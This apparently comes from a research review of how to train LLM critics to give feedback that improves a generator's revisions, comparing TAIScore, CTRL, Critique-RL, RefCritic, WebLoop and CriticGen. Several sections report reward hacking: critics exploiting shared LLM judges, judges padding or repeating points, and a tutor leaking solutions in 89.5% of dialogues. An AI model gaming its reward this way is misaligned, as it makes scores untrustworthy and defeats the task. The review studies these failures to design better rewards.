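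### A larger critic or a larger generator?

Kim and colleagues (August 2026) varied the sizes of the critic and the generator separately. They used 1,000 requests from *WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), a writing benchmark in which a language model scores each text on five criteria written for that request.

Kim and colleagues used three measures, all on a 10-point scale. A judge rated each critique before reading the revision (the open-loop rating), then read the revision and rated how much it used the critique (uptake). The third measure, gain, was the change in the benchmark score. The table shows how each measure changed when a larger model replaced a smaller one.

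| What changed | Critique rating | Uptake | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Larger critic, same generator** | | | |
| 8B to 32B, for Qwen3 4B | +0.17 | −0.17 | +0.06 |
| 8B to 32B, for Qwen3 8B | +0.13 | −0.22 | +0.09 |
| 8B to 32B, for Qwen3 32B | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| 8B to 70B, for Llama 3.2 3B | +0.32 | +0.04 | +0.13 |
| 8B to 70B, for Llama 3.1 8B | +0.33 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
| **Larger generator, same critique** | | | |
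| Qwen3 4B to 32B | Same | +1.30 | +0.38 |
| Qwen3 8B to 32B | Same | +1.00 | +0.31 |
| Llama 3B to 70B | Same | +1.76 | +0.56 |
| Llama 8B to 70B | Same | +1.09 | +0.32 |

Larger critics always received better ratings, but they increased the gain by only 0.09 points on average, and uptake stayed about the same or fell. Larger generators increased the gain by 0.39 points.

Both halves of the comparison have limitations. The larger critics' critiques were rated only 0.1 to 0.3 points higher, so the generators had only slightly better critiques to work with. The larger generator revised an answer written by the smaller one, and it would probably have improved that answer without any critique. The uptake ratings are better evidence that larger generators used the advice, but they are a model's judgments.

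Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, on tasks that include planning, logic puzzles and making code faster, where scores don't depend on a judge's taste. They used separate models to write the first answer, critique it and revise it, and changed the size of one model at a time. On the four tasks scored in percent, scores with the best and worst sizes of Qwen3 critic differed by 4 to 9 points, compared with 13 to 50 points for the reviser.

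In this study, critiques from even the tiny Qwen3 0.6B raised scores on those four tasks by an average of 4.6 to 11.1 points compared with revision without a critique. The study did not use generic or shuffled critiques as a control, so some of this benefit might have come from any request for changes. The small model's critiques were also not much worse than those of the 32B model. On logic puzzles, human raters found 64% of them free of misleading advice, compared with 70% for the larger model.

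Small revisers often made answers worse. With the other two models at 32B, revised answers scored lower than the first answers in 12 of 30 combinations of task and reviser size. Yang, Harris and colleagues examined 50 answers that the 0.6B reviser had made worse. In 41 of them, the critique was not misleading, and the reviser had typically changed correct parts of the answer while trying to follow the advice. In the other nine, it followed bad advice that the 32B reviser ignored. In the formula for selective revision, a weak generator lowers *u* and also raises *b*, the share of flagged right answers that revision spoils.

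Model size only partly explains how well a generator uses feedback. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, 19 models received feedback from a program on exactly which requirements their text still violated, such as a word count, and had up to eight revisions to fix it. Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8% while the larger Qwen3 32B reached 56.0%. When Llama 3.1 8B revised the same first drafts as other small models, it beat them by 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points on word-count tasks. One larger Qwen3 model typically left the word count unchanged when told to add up to 20 words. Claude Opus 5 also reached 99.0%, so the strongest recent models now have little trouble using this kind of feedback.

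### Advice that a generator can't carry out

A more ambitious critique can be harder to follow. Kim and colleagues give the example of a martial-arts story that Qwen3 8B had written and would also revise. Calligraphy was supposed to shape the story's characters, conflict and themes.

The 8B critic suggested a few separate additions, including a former rival and an ending that showed the effect of the hero's journey on society. The revision added the rival, expanded the mentor's role and showed villagers adopting the hero's calligraphy as a symbol of peace. The 32B critic suggested reworking the symbolism, the villain's motives, the rival's story, the climax, the ending and the dialogue so that they fitted together. The generator added a few symbols and improved one exchange, but did not connect the rival to the climax. The judge rated the 32B critic's critique higher than the 8B critic's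 (9.00 against 8.33), but its uptake was lower (3.50 against 8.75).

Kim and colleagues chose cases in which the rating rose and uptake fell, and they warn against concluding that small critics are better. Low uptake doesn't necessarily mean a worse revision, because following part of a demanding critique can improve an answer slightly more than following all of an easy one. With Qwen3 8B as the generator, the larger critic lowered average uptake by 0.22 points but raised the gain by 0.09.

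### How TAIScore assigns credit

If training rewards a critic only for how good its critiques look, a plan to rework the whole story can earn more than advice the generator could use. Rewarding only the quality of the revision can also credit the wrong critiques, because a critic that merely asks for a more engaging story earns a high reward if the generator happens to fix a plot hole.

Kim and colleagues avoid both mistakes by having the judge, gpt-oss-120B, assess the critique and the revision together. They call the result TAIScore, short for Targeted Actionable Improvement Score. The judge first gives four ratings from 1 to 10:

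1. Does the critique identify a real and important weakness, and say what to change?
2. Did the generator follow the critique?
3. Did the revision improve the aspect that the critique addressed?
4. Do the critique and the revision stay faithful to the original request?

The judge then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which is the reward. The four ratings are meant to make the judge consider each step before it chooses this score, and no formula combines them. The ambitious plan for the story would lose credit on the second question, and the vague comment would lose credit on the first and third.

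To train a critic for a particular generator, Kim and colleagues have it write four critiques of the same answer. The generator revises the answer once with each, and the judge scores all four attempts. The training signal for each critique is its score relative to the group:

signal = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four critiques score 8, 6, 5 and 5, the mean is 6, so training makes the critic more likely to write critiques like the one that scored 8 and less likely to write critiques like the two that scored 5. Since all four use the same answer and generator, the critic learns what works for that generator.

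### An 8B critic against a 120B critic

Kim and colleagues trained a Qwen3 8B critic in this way for a Qwen3 8B generator. They compared the revisions it produced on WritingBench with those from other critics and several controls. The first answers averaged 72.33 out of 100.

| Feedback | Score after revision | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.30 | +0.97 |
| A generic request to improve | 73.34 | +1.01 |
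| TAIScore critic, critiques shuffled between answers | 72.88 | +0.55 |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B critic | 73.82 | +1.49 |
| 8B critic rewarded for critique quality | 74.23 | +1.90 |
| 8B critic rewarded for better revisions | 74.44 | +2.11 |
| 8B critic rewarded with TAIScore | 75.11 | +2.78 |

The controls show that the content of the critiques mattered. The TAIScore critic's critiques raised scores by 1.77 points more than a generic request did, while critiques it had written for other answers did worse than no feedback. The generic request still achieved more than a third of the TAIScore critic's gain, and the untrained 120B critic beat the generic request by only about half a point.

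The 8B critic's win over the 120B model is evidence that training helps, but it doesn't show that small critics are better, because the 120B model did not receive the same training. Much of the advantage came from training with any of the three rewards, since 8B critics trained with the other two also beat the 120B model. TAIScore added 0.67 points over the better of those two.

Kim and colleagues also used the critiques to train the generator. For each critic, they collected revisions that a judge preferred to the first answers, and trained the generator to favour them. Answering without any critique, the trained generator scored 75.41 with the 120B critic's revisions and 75.96 with the TAIScore critic's. Updating the critic and the generator in turn for three rounds raised this to 76.72, which suggests that a critic can become less suited to its generator as the generator improves. These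 differences are small, and the published margins of error come from sampling each trained model three times, so they don't show how much scores would vary between training runs.

Finally, Kim and colleagues tested whether a critic trained for one generator works for another. They trained three copies of the same 8B critic, each for a different generator, and then used each copy to train Qwen3 8B.

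| Critic trained for | Gain | Score of the trained Qwen3 8B generator |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | +3.63 | 75.96 |
| Qwen3 4B | +2.75 | 75.08 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +2.29 | 74.62 |

The mismatched critics achieved 76% and 63% of the gain. However, the untrained 120B critic outscored both, at 75.41, so the small critic beat it only when trained with the generator it was helping. The comparison also lacks an untrained 8B critic, so it can't show how much of the mismatched critics' usefulness came from training and how much they had from the start.

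### When a model supplies both the reward and the evaluation

Almost every number in this experiment depends on an LLM judge. Gpt-oss-120B rated the critiques and their uptake, supplied the training reward and chose the revisions used to train the generator. Other language models scored the final benchmarks. A critic could therefore learn to exploit biases that these models share.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observed something similar when they trained a model to answer medical and science questions. A judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and a panel of three frontier models reviewed its decisions. With gpt-oss-120B as the judge, the panel unanimously rejected 15% to 28% of the criteria that the model had newly earned credit for, and that share did not grow during training. With the weaker GPT-4o mini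 as the judge, the share started higher and rose to 65% in medicine and 75% in science.

A good judge didn't fully solve the problem. Judges that used the criteria preferred the trained model's answers, but judges asked about overall quality preferred the untrained model's. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues rewarded answers directly. TAIScore rewards critiques, and its judge is instructed to penalise unnecessary length, so the distortion may be weaker there, although the judge is the same model.

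Claude Opus 4.8 usually picked the same best critique as gpt-oss-120B, which only partly answers this concern. When several critiques tied for the top score, the judges counted as agreeing if they had any top critique in common. On pairs of critiques where both judges had a preference, they agreed 77.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The critiques also came from Qwen3 8B without the TAIScore training, so the check couldn't detect any tricks that a critic learned from its reward.

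Human readers provide stronger support. Three university students compared answers to 50 WritingBench prompts without knowing which system had written them. By majority vote, they preferred the answers from the generator trained with the TAIScore critic on 35 prompts and those from the generator trained with the 120B critic on 7. They also preferred the version from three rounds of joint training to the single-round version, by 36 prompts to 5. The students saw only the final answers, though, so the evidence that the generator improved by following the critiques still comes from LLM judges.

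## Can critics be trained to write feedback that works?

Training can make a critic's feedback more useful, but how much more depends on the comparison. Yu and colleagues (RCO) and Kim and colleagues (TAIScore) rewarded critics based on the revisions a generator made using their critiques, with an LLM judging whether each revision was better. For programs and maths problems, researchers can instead check revisions with tests or an answer key. *RL4F* (2023), an early version of the idea, trained a small critic to repair GPT-3's outputs without changing GPT-3 itself.

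### CTRL: learning from test results

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CTRL, a method used to train a critic for code. The critic and the generator both started as Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and only the critic changed during training. Each critique contains an analysis of the program, suggestions for improving it and a verdict.

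Training began with supervised examples. The researchers ran the generator's programs on tests and turned the results into hints. If a program failed some of its tests, for instance, the hint gave the input, the expected output and the actual output. The model wrote a critique using the hint, and the researchers then fine-tuned the critic to produce the same critique from only the problem and the code, which are all it sees in use.

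In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the critic wrote eight critiques of the same program, and the generator revised the program once with each. A critique received a reward of 1 if the revised program passed every test and 0 if it didn't. As with TAIScore, training favoured critiques that scored above their group's average.

The table shows results after one revision on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. Xie and colleagues' figures for fixes and breaks add up only if they are shares of all answers, so the table gives fix and break rates calculated from them.

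| Critic | Programs that pass | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first programs) | 7.9% | – | – |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.4% | 2.5% | 23% |
| After supervised training | 8.4% | 3.8% | 38% |
| After reinforcement learning (CTRL) | 11.8% | 5.1% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 10.7% | 5.3% | 26% |

Supervised training improved the critic's verdicts but not the pass rate, because its feedback broke more working programs. Reinforcement learning doubled the untrained critic's fix rate and halved its break rate. The finished critic's feedback fixed about as many programs as GPT-4o's and broke fewer than half as many. It also matched the feedback of an untrained Qwen2.5-Coder that could read the test results before writing its critique.

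The gains were smaller on easier problems. One revision raised the pass rate from 30.5% to 33.2% on LiveCodeBench and from 77.8% to 78.8% on MBPP+. On MBPP+, the trained critic fixed fewer programs than the untrained one, but its pass rate was higher because it broke fewer correct ones. Five rounds of revision raised the pass rate on CodeContests to 16.2%, about twice the starting rate, but added almost nothing beyond the first revision on the other two benchmarks.

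Xie and colleagues also tested whether the critic could help a stronger generator, GPT-4o. On CodeContests, where GPT-4o was clearly the stronger coding model, its pass rate rose from 20.6% to 23.0% after one revision and 25.5% after five. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did better with the untrained critic (35.4%) than with the trained one (33.4%). Averaged over the three benchmarks, training the critic added 0.7 points after one revision and 2.1 after five. So a weaker critic helped a stronger generator, but most of the evidence comes from one benchmark.

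### Three rewards and how they fail

CTRL rewards a critique whenever the revised answer is right. Xi and colleagues tested this reward and two alternatives on GSM8K, using a critic and a generator with 3 billion parameters each.

| First answer → revision | Revision reward | Change reward | Correction reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
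| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The revision reward and the change reward both made the critic too cautious. It turned fewer right answers into wrong ones but hardly got better at fixing wrong ones. The correction reward made it too aggressive, so it fixed more wrong answers but kept making right ones wrong. Accuracy after revision was disappointing with all three rewards.

The table helps explain this. The change reward equals the revision reward minus a term for the first answer, which the critic can't influence. With either reward, a fix gains one point and a break loses one. With the correction reward, a fix still gains one point but a break loses only 0.2.

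Suppose a critic can't tell which answers are wrong, and that when it asks for a change, the generator is as likely to fix a wrong answer as to break a right one. With the revision or change reward, asking for a change raises the critic's expected reward only if the answer is more likely to be wrong than right. With the correction reward, it does so whenever the chance of a wrong answer is above one in six. The 3B generator got about 66% of GSM8K questions right, so about one in three of its answers was wrong. The critic would therefore get the most reward by leaving every answer alone under the revision or change reward, and by challenging every answer under the correction reward. A weight between 0.2 and 1 would only change the error rate above which challenging every answer is better.

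The verdicts of Xi and colleagues' critics drifted in a similar way, though these critics were not as blind. Each reward improved their verdicts on either the right answers or the wrong ones and worsened them on the other. A critic that approves more answers will show this pattern, because it accepts more of the right answers and misses more errors.

*ReCrit* (2026) describes a related problem in training the generator. A reward based only on the final answer gives the same score to a repaired answer as to one that was right all along, and the same score to a right answer abandoned under criticism as to a failure on a question that was too hard. *ReCrit* therefore scores the four transitions separately: wrong to right, right to right, right to wrong, and wrong to wrong.

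### Verdicts first, advice second

Xi and colleagues' remedy, Critique-RL, trains discrimination before helpfulness. In the first stage, the critic earns a verdict reward of 1 when its verdict matches the answer key and 0 otherwise:

stage I reward = verdict reward − *β* × drift from the supervised critic

In the second stage, the revision reward returns, but the verdict reward stays:

stage II reward = revision reward + *β*₁ × verdict reward − *β*₂ × drift from the stage I critic

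Drift here is the KL divergence, which measures how far the critic's output probabilities have moved. Penalising it keeps the critic from losing what it has already learned. The weight on the verdict reward, *β*₁, is 0.2 in the main text and 0.9 in an appendix, so it isn't clear how strongly the second stage depends on verdicts.

For the main tests, Xi and colleagues trained critics on three sets of maths questions (MATH, GSM8K and AQuA) and also tested them on two sets not used for training (SVAMP and TheoremQA). The table gives averages in percent for Qwen2.5-7B, which served as both critic and generator. STaR repeatedly fine-tunes the critic on its own successful critiques. Retroformer and CTRL use reinforcement learning with rewards based on the revision, and Xi and colleagues retrained both for maths.

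| Critic | Accuracy, familiar sets | Accuracy, unfamiliar sets | Right verdicts, familiar sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 49.9 | – |
| Supervised training | 63.4 | 51.8 | 71.9 |
| STaR | 64.2 | Not reported | 74.3 |
| Retroformer | 65.5 | 52.0 | 71.9 |
| CTRL | 66.7 | 53.1 | 75.5 |
| Critique-RL | 70.6 | 55.6 | 84.6 |

Xi and colleagues highlight gains of 9.02 points on familiar sets and 5.70 on unfamiliar ones, measured against the generator's first answers. Measured against CTRL, the gains are 3.9 and 2.5 points. Most of the 5.70-point gain on unfamiliar sets comes from SVAMP, whose arithmetic word problems resemble those in GSM8K. Accuracy rose by 9.4 points on SVAMP and 2.0 on TheoremQA.

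Xi and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method, using the 3B model.

| Version | MATH | AQuA |
|---|---|---|
| Full Critique-RL | 48.6 | 56.7 |
| No stage I | 47.6 | 53.9 |
| No stage II | 45.9 | 54.7 |
| Stage II without the verdict reward or drift penalty | 47.3 | 53.5 |
| Stage II with the change reward | 48.2 | 53.9 |
| Stage II with the correction reward | 47.7 | 54.7 |

On MATH, the second stage contributed 2.7 points and the first stage 1.0. Once the critic had learned to judge, switching among the three revision-based rewards changed the score by less than a point, which is consistent with poor discrimination having caused the earlier failures. The differences on AQuA look larger, but they amount to only five to eight answers because the test has 254 questions.

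Better verdicts account for only part of the improvement. When the answer key supplied the verdict and the critic only had to give advice, Critique-RL still beat the other methods.

The study never had the generator revise without a critique, and one result suggests that this control would have mattered. When the generator was a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, its accuracy on TheoremQA started at 21.6%. A supervised critic raised it to 29.8%, although only 24% of the critic's verdicts were right, about what it would have scored by approving every answer. The Critique-RL critic was right twice as often but raised accuracy only to 30.4%. Most of the gain with either critic may have come from the generator making a second attempt or writing a more readable final answer.

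### How much does the revision reward add?

*RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar two-step method three months before Critique-RL, and its results separate the effects of the two rewards more clearly. The generator, Qwen2.5-14B, solved 14.4% of the problems from the 2025 AIME competition. A critic with supervised training judged 80.6% of the solutions correctly, but revising with its feedback raised accuracy only to 15.0%. The critic often reached the right verdict through poor reasoning, or restated the problem instead of giving advice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct verdicts raised accuracy after revision to 18.5%, and adding a reward for successful revisions raised it to 21.2%.

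With a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model in both roles, the verdict reward again helped, but adding the revision reward changed accuracy by only +1.2, −0.7 and −0.1 points on three tests.

Verdict training helped revision in this case, although it made judges' comments vaguer in the work of Wang, Liu and colleagues. Their judges chose between two answers, often to open-ended requests, and could base that choice on style. A critic usually has to find the error to judge a single maths solution reliably, so rewarding correct verdicts also encourages some of the work that a good critique needs.

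For sarcasm detection, *ProCrit* (2026) also trains a critic with both rewards, one for accurate scores and another for feedback that visibly improves a frozen generator's answer.

### WebLoop: training the critic and the generator together

Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, applied the two-stage idea to interactive web pages in October 2026. In their system, WebLoop, a single model (Qwen3.5-9B) writes a page, critiques it and revises it, and training improves all three skills at once. As critic, the model reads the code and predicts which requirements the page meets. Tests in a real browser show whether it was right. Meng and colleagues define two scores:

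*D* (discrimination) = share of unmet requirements it recognises + share of met requirements it recognises − 1

*H* (helpfulness) = average test score of three revisions − test score of the original page

A critic gets a *D* of 0 if it calls every requirement broken or if it approves everything, so *D* discourages both habits that Xi and colleagues observed. WebLoop rewards *D* alone for the first 15 updates and *H* + 0.2*D* after that. The table shows scores out of 100 on two benchmarks, before and after revision.

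| Training of the critic | WebRise | WebGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| *D* only | 36.9 → 40.5 | 26.6 → 33.2 |
| *H* only | 34.3 → 38.0 | 22.7 → 34.6 |
| Both from the start | 37.3 → 39.5 | 29.1 → 33.2 |
| *D* first, then both (WebLoop) | 39.1 → 41.5 | 34.2 → 38.9 |
| No critique; trained to write and revise | 35.6 → 40.0 | 22.6 → 26.7 |
| No training at all | 30.2 → 32.8 | 23.5 → 31.1 |

The staged reward gave the best final pages on both benchmarks, but most of WebLoop's advantage was already in its first drafts. Revision added 2.4 and 4.7 points in WebLoop, compared with 4.4 and 4.1 in the version with no critique. The largest gain from revision, 11.9 points, came with the critic trained on *H* alone, where the first drafts were much weaker. Better drafts may leave harder faults to repair, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to WebLoop. Still, the results are clearer evidence for training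 the whole loop than for a staged reward producing better feedback.

Another test suggests that training the critic helps. When Meng and colleagues kept the generator fixed and used critics from later in training, the revised pages improved. However, their adaptation of Critique-RL, which trains only the critic, scored 33.8 on WebRise and 28.5 on WebGen-Bench, and the second score is below that of the untrained loop.

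One example shows why verdicts alone are too coarse a reward. Two critiques of a petition page gave identical verdicts on every requirement, and both reported that signing didn't work. One traced the fault to code that confused opening a petition with signing it, and the revision fixed the page. The other suggested changing how the dialog closed. The generator made that change, but signing still failed. *D* scores the two critiques the same, and only *H* can differ between them.

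*H* has its own weakness, because it also penalises the critic for the generator's mistakes. In another case, the critique correctly asked for a missing piece of code, but the revision left it out. Averaging over three revisions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### CriticGen: imitating a stronger model

In *CriticGen*, Du, Zuo and colleagues (September 2026) trained small models to imitate GPT-5, with no reward for revisions. GPT-5 had written criteria for each answer and, for each criterion, a score, a reason, a suggestion and a rewritten answer. In the test, the trained model produced all of these itself, and GPT-5 scored the original and the rewritten answer on the same criterion.

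With Qwen2.5-7B as the base, CriticGen improved 73.17% of the answers and made 6.72% of them worse, while the untrained model improved 69.49% and worsened 10.76%. Larger untrained models did about as well as CriticGen. Ministral 3 14B improved 73.79% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-32B worsened only 4.3%.

Training raised the match between the 7B model's suggestions and GPT-5's from 0.48 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it raised the share of improved answers by less than four percentage points. A critique's similarity to a strong model's is therefore a poor guide to whether it will improve an answer.

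The clearest sign that the critiques helped comes from a 4-billion-parameter version. It improved 73.5% of answers when it wrote a score, a reason and a suggestion before rewriting, and 62.4% when it had learned only to rewrite. Writing critiques also gave it more to learn from and more room to reason, so the advice may not explain the whole difference.

An answer counts as improved in these percentages if its score rises on one criterion, even if it is still wrong or has become worse in some other way, so the percentages are not fix and break rates. Since GPT-5 both wrote the training examples and graded the results, a model that picked up GPT-5's preferences would score well.

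### A critic can learn to give away the answer

Rewarding a critic for correct revisions can train it to leak solutions. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) measured the consequences in tutoring, where the problem is similar. They trained a 7-billion-parameter tutor to help Llama 3.1 8B, which played the student, with maths problems.

| Tutor | Rise in the student's solve rate | Dialogues that give away the solution |
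|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Rewarded only for the student's success | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Also penalised for poor teaching (strong penalty) | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

The tutor incurred a penalty when LLM judges found that it had leaked the solution or otherwise taught unhelpfully. Even with this penalty, the trained tutor helped the student almost twice as much as the untrained one. But 15 points of the apparent improvement in teaching disappeared once the tutor had to stop giving answers away.

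CTRL's prompt tells the critic not to give direct solutions, but its reward doesn't penalize them, and Xie and colleagues don't report how often critiques include them. In one of their examples, the critic recommended a suitable data structure and listed the steps of an algorithm for using it, so the generator had little left to do but write the code.

Later work builds the restriction on revealing answers into training. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) penalises a tutor for saying anything false or giving away the solution, which includes leaving the student only a trivial step. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests a version that discards feedback containing the reference answer unless the student's solution already contained it. This rule still allows feedback to include partial solutions, as does the leak check in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*.

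### Finding a reward, and fitting the generator

CTRL, Critique-RL, RefCritic and WebLoop all need tasks that a program can check, and preparing these tasks can take considerable work. For example, Meng and colleagues had three frontier models build reference pages for each task, and kept the task only if all three worked well enough in a browser.

For tasks without an answer key, another model has to supply the reward. Xi and colleagues tried this with news summaries. Their critic raised the average score by 1.12 points, compared with 0.25 for an untrained critic, but the same model provided both the training reward and the scores.

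Rewarding a critique for resembling a human one avoids the need to check revisions, but Wang, Wang and colleagues found that judges exploited this reward too. When the reward counted how many of the human critique's points the judge covered, the judge wrote far too many points. When they also penalised irrelevant points, longer training led the judge to repeat the same point, and its verdicts got worse.

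As with TAIScore, a critic may be less useful to a generator it didn't train with. Xi and colleagues trained their 7B generator on 12,000 examples of revision before training the critic. When the 7B critic instead gave feedback to Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy rose by 1.2 points on a subset of MATH and 2.1 on TheoremQA. The larger model had less room to improve on MATH, but not on TheoremQA, where its accuracy started at 21.4%.

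### Would more samples have done as well?

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested two well-known revision methods on models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Both methods did worse than a majority vote over fresh answers that used the same number of tokens, but their critics had no special training.

Critique-RL did better in this kind of comparison. On MATH, its 7B models reached 58.4% with one answer, one critique and one revision. Xi and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the generator without a critic. A majority vote over three of that generator's answers reached 52.4%, and a vote over twelve reached 56.8%. This is good evidence that a trained critic can be worth the computation it uses at run time, although the comparison is based on the number of calls, not tokens, and critiques differ in length from answers.

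Reranking the samples with the critic would also be a stronger baseline than majority voting, since this critic gives the right verdict on 85% of MATH answers. Tang, Xiang and colleagues tested a similar method, in which RefCritic discarded answers it judged wrong before a vote. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2025.

| Generator | One revision | Vote over eight answers | Vote over eight, after the critic's filter |
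|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.2% | 19.2% | 21.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 56.3% | 61.6% | 65.2% |

The filtered vote needs eight answers and eight critiques, while a revision needs only three calls, so the two methods don't use equal compute. With the weaker generator, revision was nearly as accurate as the filtered vote with far fewer calls. With the reasoning model, even a plain vote beat revision by five points, and the critic was most useful as a judge.
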